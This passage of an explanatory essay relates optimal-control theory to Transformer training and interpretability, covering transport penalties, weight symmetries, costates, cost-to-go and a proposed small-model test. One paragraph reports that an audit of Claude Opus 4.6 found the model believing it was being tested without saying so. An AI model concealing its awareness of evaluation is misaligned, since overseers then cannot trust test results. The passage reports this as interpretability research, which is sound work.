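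$$\text{loss}+\frac{\lambda\,\Delta t}{2}\sum_m\big\|f(X_m,t_m;\theta)\big\|^2.$$

The second term is the *transport penalty*, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty is lowest when each token travels in a straight line at constant speed. Suppose a token has to move from 0 to 1 in four steps. If each move is 0.25, the squares of the moves sum to 0.25. If the token overshoots to 1.5 and comes back, with moves of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the squares sum to 1.

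The penalty also makes the token stop short of its target. With a squared-error loss and a total depth of 1, the best constant speed for a token moving from 0 towards a target of 1 is $2/(2+\lambda)$. The token stops at about 0.67 if $\lambda=1$ and about 0.95 if $\lambda=0.1$.

The shape of an optimal path depends on what the designer penalises. Under the transport penalty, the tokens move steadily through all the layers, whereas under a penalty on the weights they can follow a turnpike, doing most of their moving near the first and last layers. If only the feed-forward weights are penalised, attention can pull tokens into a cluster without adding to the penalty, but the transport penalty applies to that movement as much as to any other.

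In their theory, Kan and colleagues optimise the tokens' velocity directly as a function of their positions and depth, which is the closed-loop reading of a layer. They prove that the problem has a unique solution if and only if $\lambda>0$. Without the penalty, infinitely many velocities reach the same loss, including some that send tokens along winding paths. Even with the penalty, the weights need not be unique, since different weights can compute the same function.

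They also prove that an optimally trained model responds in a limited way to changes in its input. If the labels are the same, two inputs a distance $r$ apart give outputs at most

$$\frac{L}{1-TL^2/\lambda}\,r$$

apart, where $T$ is the total depth and $L$ measures how much the output layer can magnify its input. The theorem requires $\lambda>TL^2$. With $T=1$, $L=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, the factor is about 0.67. For the weaker penalty of $\lambda=0.01$ that they used on some image tasks, $L$ would have to be below 0.1.

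### The seven experiments

Kan and colleagues compared their model with standard Transformers on seven tasks. The table gives each model's test accuracy or loss at its best point during training and at the end.

| Task | Parameters, baseline and OT | Baseline, best / final | OT without penalty, best / final | OT with penalty, best / final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes (accuracy) | 0.86M, 0.65M | 87.4% / 86.6% | Training failed | 89.9% / 89.3% |
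| Handwritten digits (accuracy) | 93K, 18K | 93.0% / 93.0% | 96.8% / 96.8% | 97.1% / 97.1% |
| Cats and dogs (accuracy) | 1.77M, 1.48M | 79.3% / 77.6% | 78.8% / 78.2% | 79.5% / 79.0% |
| Film reviews (accuracy) | 4.74M, 2.37M | 83.9% / 83.7% | 82.7% / 82.1%* | 84.6% / 83.7% |
| Shakespeare by character, nanoGPT (loss) | 10.65M, 6.16M | 1.47 / 2.68 | Not reported | 1.44 / 1.44 |
| Shakespeare by word, GPT-2 (loss) | 123.7M, 123.7M | 4.91 / 5.18 | Not reported | 4.87 / 4.96 |
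| Web text, GPT-2 (loss) | 123.7M, 123.7M | 3.20 / 3.21 | Not reported | 3.02 / 3.03 |

*Training failed without a penalty, so this result uses a very small one, $\lambda=0.001$.

The paper's most striking result is a 46% reduction in test loss for nanoGPT, from 2.68 to 1.44. Most of that difference arises because the baseline overfitted late in training. The baseline's lowest loss was 1.47, so the new model would be only about 2% better than a baseline trained with early stopping. But the new model used 42% fewer parameters and didn't overfit.

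The result on web text is more impressive, because the loss fell by 5.6% even though the baseline barely overfitted. The web-text comparison in the table uses one training run per model. Kan and colleagues report a larger reduction for GPT-2, 9.3%, in the abstract of the published conference version.

The new models also do more computation than the baselines, applying their blocks 8 to 20 times for each input instead of once. On the digits, repetition without any penalty raised accuracy from 93.0% to 96.8%, and the penalty added only 0.3 points. On the film reviews, however, repetition with almost no penalty was worse than the baseline, and the full penalty closed the gap.

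But extra computation doesn't always help. An older design that repeats each block separately did no better than the baseline on the film reviews and did worse on cats and dogs. For the three text-generation tasks, the published comparisons don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of repetition.

In slides for the conference, Kan and colleagues report further tests with noise that was absent from the training data. They removed points from the 3D shapes, replaced random parts of the text and added noise to the digits. The new models did much better than the baselines when the noise was strong, which fits the theorem that limits how much the output changes when the input changes.

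These experiments support the transport penalty as a way to train networks, but they don't show that ordinary Transformers, which are trained without it, move their tokens along short, straight paths. Even in the new models, straight paths are a property of the theoretical optimum, which training may not reach. One could check whether the trained models' paths are straight by using fewer steps. If every token moved in a straight line at constant speed, a single large step would give the same output as all 8 to 20 small ones. Kan and colleagues suggest that fewer steps may be enough, but leave testing this for future work.

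## What does the control view leave unexplained about a trained network?

The control view defines the problem that a network's weights should solve, but it doesn't explain how a trained network solves it. Akman and colleagues nevertheless present their framework mainly as a way to better understand the structure of Transformers, and they prove that optimal weights exist. They argue that this structure "is not really understood", because developers rely on gradient descent for a system that is generally neither convex nor differentiable.

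The conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from the use of gradient descent. The network with two multiplying layers has a non-convex loss, and gradient descent can get stuck on it. Yet we can write down all its optimal weights, which are the pairs within the limits for which $(1+w_0)(1+w_1)=4$. Conversely, a program could find the best setting on a grid by trying every one, without explaining how the network works. Developers use gradient descent because they have no practical way to find a global optimum, and understanding the network better might not change that.

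"Structure" can also mean either the architecture of a Transformer or the computation that training puts into its weights. A few formulas specify the architecture completely, but researchers don't understand the computation well.

### Different weights, same network

One obstacle is that many different sets of weights define the same network. For example, rotating a query and a key in the same way doesn't change their inner product, which is the attention score. If the query is (1, 2) and the key is (3, 1), the score is 5. A quarter turn changes them to (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and the score is still 5.

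To rotate every query and key, one replaces $Q$ with $MQ$ and $K$ with $MK$, where $M$ is *orthogonal*, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Since $M^\top M$ is the identity matrix,

$$(MQx)\cdot(MKz)=x^\top Q^\top M^\top M K z=(Qx)\cdot(Kz).$$

In the smallest GPT-2, each attention head's queries have 64 entries, so they can be rotated in 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 independent directions. Many newer models use rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that such encodings can reduce this freedom to rotate the queries.

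Reordering the hidden units of a feed-forward stage doesn't change the network's output either, provided the rows of $A$ and $b$ and the columns of $W$ are reordered the same way. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 hidden units per layer, and the number of ways to order them has more than 9,000 digits. One can also reorder whole attention heads, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists a less obvious case, in which adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a token's scores equally and the softmax cancels the shift.

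Because of these symmetries, the optimal control sequence is not unique. Akman and colleagues measure the size of the weights by the sum of their squares, which a rotation preserves. If the designer allows all weights up to a certain size, rotating an optimal set of queries and keys produces another optimal set, and there are usually infinitely many. A penalty on squared weights is the same for every rotation, but it does rule out some other equivalent weights, such as those obtained by multiplying $Q$ by a number and dividing $K$ by it. With single-number queries and keys, the weights 4 and 1 give the same scores as 2 and 2, but their squares add up to 17 instead of 8.

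Even averaging two optimal sets of weights can give a bad set. In the toy experiment of Akman and colleagues, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the target function multiplies each inner product by 0.3. Ignoring positions, a layer reproduces the target's scores if $Q^\top K$ is 0.6 times the identity. This holds when $Q$ and $K$ are both $\sqrt{0.6}$ times the identity, and also when both are $-\sqrt{0.6}$ times the identity. The average of these two solutions is zero, which makes every token attend equally to all the others. For this reason, researchers who merge trained models try to align the models' weights first. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) extends the symmetries they can use from reorderings to rotations.

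### What the function does determine

Some properties of the weights are not arbitrary, despite the symmetries. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, two sets of weights that give the same multi-head attention function can differ only by the order of the heads and by invertible changes of basis within each head. One condition is that no two heads have the same product $Q^\top K$. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves a similar result for *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads share keys and values, so they must also share a change of basis.

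The function therefore determines each head's $Q^\top K$, as well as the product of its value matrix and the output matrix that follows it in an ordinary Transformer. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) says that the symmetries explain why individual heads can't be uniquely identified, but under these conditions only the order of the heads is arbitrary.

A designer could remove the redundancy by treating the products as the controls. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that the limited rank of the value–output product makes this difficult. In the smallest GPT-2, this product has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries but a rank of at most 64, so a designer who ignored the limit would be optimising a different model.

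Hidden units are also better defined than the entries of a query. The nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so one can reorder the units without changing the network's output, but generally can't rotate them into mixtures. This makes it more reasonable to treat a hidden unit as a candidate for a meaningful part of the network, though it doesn't prove that the unit has a recognisable role.

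Optimal controls can also differ in ways that change the intermediate states. In the multiplying network, the weights (1, 1) and (2, 1/3) both turn 1 into 4, but the state between the layers is 2 with the first pair and 3 with the second. If a hidden unit is never active on the training data, its outgoing weights can take any allowed values without affecting the training loss, but they would affect the network's output on a new input that activated the unit.

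### Features and circuits

Interpretability researchers look in trained networks for *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, and *circuits*, groups of connected features that produce a behaviour. Giunti and Garavaglia draw on a philosophical account of the mechanistic explanation such work should provide. Such an explanation identifies a system's components and operations, and shows how their organisation produces the phenomenon. The control view identifies components, the layers and weights, but it gives the same description of a network that translates French and one that sorts numbers, except for the data and the loss.

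Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give an example of the missing detail in *Circuits Updates*. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, on 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement that the user intended harm came before each question.

The researchers traced the wrong answers to attention. Harm-detecting features acting through the keys interacted with a refusal feature acting through the queries, which lowered the attention scores on the correct option. To test this, they *steered* the model by pushing its activity away from the refusal feature. Changing that one feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

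The frozen weights are compatible with this explanation, but we could not have predicted it from their optimality. If $r$ and $h$ are the directions of a refusal feature and a harm feature, their interaction contributes $(Qr)\cdot(Kh)$ to the score. Applying the same rotation to the queries and keys doesn't change this number, so it is a real property of the network. But the control view doesn't identify $r$ and $h$ as the directions to examine or explain what they represent. It also doesn't show whether the wrong answers lowered the training loss or were a side effect of something else that did.

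Features and circuits also have an identification problem. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. The steering experiment by Goel and colleagues is stronger evidence than a plausible label because it changed the behaviour in the predicted direction.

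Interpretability researchers have not produced a complete account of a large model either. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, December 3, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team long focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year has shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Another is the growing need to investigate the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

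Less complete methods are making progress. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

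Some researchers are also more optimistic about understanding the mechanisms themselves. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron responses in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and only about 2–4% are not yet understood. If that holds up, researchers could understand many of the parts without a theory of why training produced them, but they would still have to explain how the parts work together.

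### Harmful parts in an optimal network

Optimality is a property of the whole set of weights, so it doesn't imply that every part is useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) splits a one-layer Transformer into *virtual weights*, the direct effects of one interpretable component on another. Some virtual weights connect components that have no useful relationship, because the components communicate through vectors with a limited number of dimensions. These *interference weights* are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

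An optimal network can contain harmful interference. Suppose a linear network has to copy its input, which is equally often (1, 0) or (0, 1), but can pass only a single number from input to output. It could keep the first entry and drop the second, which gives a squared error of 0 on (1, 0) and 1 on (0, 1). Or it could multiply both entries by about 0.71 on the way in and again on the way out, which turns either input into (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. The average error is 0.5 in both cases, and no weights can do better.

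In the network that outputs (0.5, 0.5), each entry interferes with the other. Removing only the interference would halve the error, but the network can't do this because it has only a single number in the middle. A researcher therefore can't tell from a network's optimality alone whether it has dropped one feature or blurred two together. Optimality also doesn't justify looking for a purpose behind every connection.

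### Costates as attributions

The costate is the closest link between the two fields, because many attribution methods use the same backward calculation that computes it. They estimate how much a component matters by multiplying a gradient at the component's output by the change in that output if the component were removed. When the gradient is of the loss, it is the costate.

In a well-trained network, however, the costate may show almost nothing. With weights (1, 1), the multiplying network outputs exactly 4, so the final costate is 2(4 − 4) = 0, and all the earlier ones are zero too. Removing what the last layer adds would lower the output to 2 and raise the loss from 0 to 4, but the costate gives an estimated change in loss of zero. A researcher can avoid this by using the gradient of the output instead of the gradient of the loss, which gives the correct estimate that the output would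 drop by 2.

Costates may be more informative where a network has to compromise. In the additive network, the best weights take the inputs 1 and 3 to −1 and 1, so the costates of the two examples are −2 and 2. They sum to zero, as they must at an optimum that isn't on the edge of the allowed range. Their opposite signs show that one example would benefit from a higher control and the other from a lower one. In a larger network, the same comparison could show which training examples would benefit from opposite changes to the same weights.

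The *Jacobian* of a layer is the matrix that gives the sensitivity of each output to each entry of that layer's state. Multiplying its transpose by the gradient of the loss gives the costate. The *Jacobian lens*, a recent interpretability tool, averages these matrices over many token positions and uses the result to read out the concepts that a model represents at an intermediate layer.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version, the J++ lens, in the October issue of *Circuits Updates*. Some positions have very noisy gradients, so the J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor readouts. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Neither lens computes a costate, because both average over many positions and neither uses a loss. The lenses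 help a researcher see what a state represents, whereas a costate shows which small changes to the state would lower the loss.

### How much of the task is still achievable?

The cost-to-go could show which layers of a trained network put a lower loss out of reach. One would run the training data through the trained layers and calculate, after each layer, the lowest loss that the remaining layers could still reach with different weights. From one layer to the next, this number stays the same if the layer's weights keep that loss within reach, and rises if they don't. The increases add up to the difference between the network's final loss and the lowest possible loss.

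The multiplying network shows how this differs from a gradient. Its input is 1, its target is 4, and its weights must stay between −2 and 2.

| Weights | State after layer one | Cost-to-go at start | Cost-to-go after layer one | Final loss | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 | −5, −7.5 |
| (−2, −2) | −1 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 6, 6 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0, 0 |

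With weights (0.5, 0), a different last layer could still turn 1.5 into 4, so all of the loss arises in that layer. With weights (−2, −2), the state after layer one is −1. The last layer can multiply it by anything from −1 to 3, so the output can't exceed 1 and the loss must be at least 9. The gradients for the two weights are equal at (−2, −2), so they don't show which layer put the target out of reach.

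The two layers are interchangeable here, so the problem isn't in the first layer alone. Changing only the first weight wouldn't help either. The cost-to-go differs between the two layers only because it allows later layers to be adjusted to earlier ones.

Interpretability researchers often use *probes*, small models trained to extract information from a network's internal vectors. The cost-to-go resembles a probe with exactly the capacity of the remaining layers. A simple probe may miss an answer that those layers could compute, while a very powerful one may find an answer that they couldn't.

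Akman and colleagues' grid algorithm already computes the cost-to-go, but they use it to choose weights for tiny networks, not to analyse trained models. For a larger network, a researcher could freeze the early layers and retrain the later ones. The resulting loss is an upper bound on the cost-to-go, so a high loss could mean either that the cost-to-go is high or that the retraining failed to find the best weights.

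### From weights back to an objective

Control theorists also study the reverse problem, *inverse optimal control*, in which they start from given controls and look for a cost that those controls minimise. This works best when most of the cost is already known. Suppose a researcher finds both weights of the multiplying network at 0.88 and knows that training minimised the squared error plus $\lambda(w_0^2+w_1^2)$, with an unknown $\lambda$. Setting the gradient to zero gives

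$$\lambda=\frac{\big(4-(1+w)^2\big)(1+w)}{w}\approx 1,$$

which is the penalty that produced those weights.

Without such knowledge, too many costs fit the same weights. In the additive network with inputs 1 and 3, the weights (−1, −1) are optimal whether the targets are both 0 or are −1 and 1. They are also optimal for a loss that is always zero, as any weights would be. The calculation can also mislead if training stopped early or got stuck, because the weights then don't minimise the cost. Even a correctly inferred cost would describe what training minimised, which may not match any goal represented inside the network.

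### A test on a small model

To add something to interpretability, the control reading should predict a result that existing methods miss. A suitable test task would have a known number of steps. Suppose each input is a shuffled list of links, such as A→C, B→D and C→F, followed by a starting letter, and the network has to name the letter two links away. From A, the answer is F. If each link is a single token, one attention layer can find the link from A and copy C, and the next can find the link from C and copy F.

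Researchers could train many small three-layer networks on this task and keep the ones that fail. They would examine the state after each layer with probes, gradient attribution and an estimate of the cost-to-go, and use each measure to predict which networks would recover if only the later layers were retrained. The cost-to-go estimate would have to come from a method other than retraining, such as a search over a coarse grid of weights, because otherwise the retraining result would be used to predict itself.

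The most informative failures would be networks whose first two layers leave the input almost unchanged. The state would still contain every link, so a powerful probe could find the answer. But only one layer would remain for a task that needs two steps, so the cost-to-go should be high. On the control view, retraining the last layer should then fail, but adding a fourth layer and training the last two together should succeed. If the first two layers had instead erased the link from C to F, adding layers wouldn't help.

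Gradient attribution probably wouldn't separate these cases, because it measures the effect of small changes to the existing computation. A powerful probe would detect the erased link, but its result wouldn't depend on how many layers were left. If a simpler probe predicted the recoveries equally well, there would be little reason to calculate the cost-to-go.
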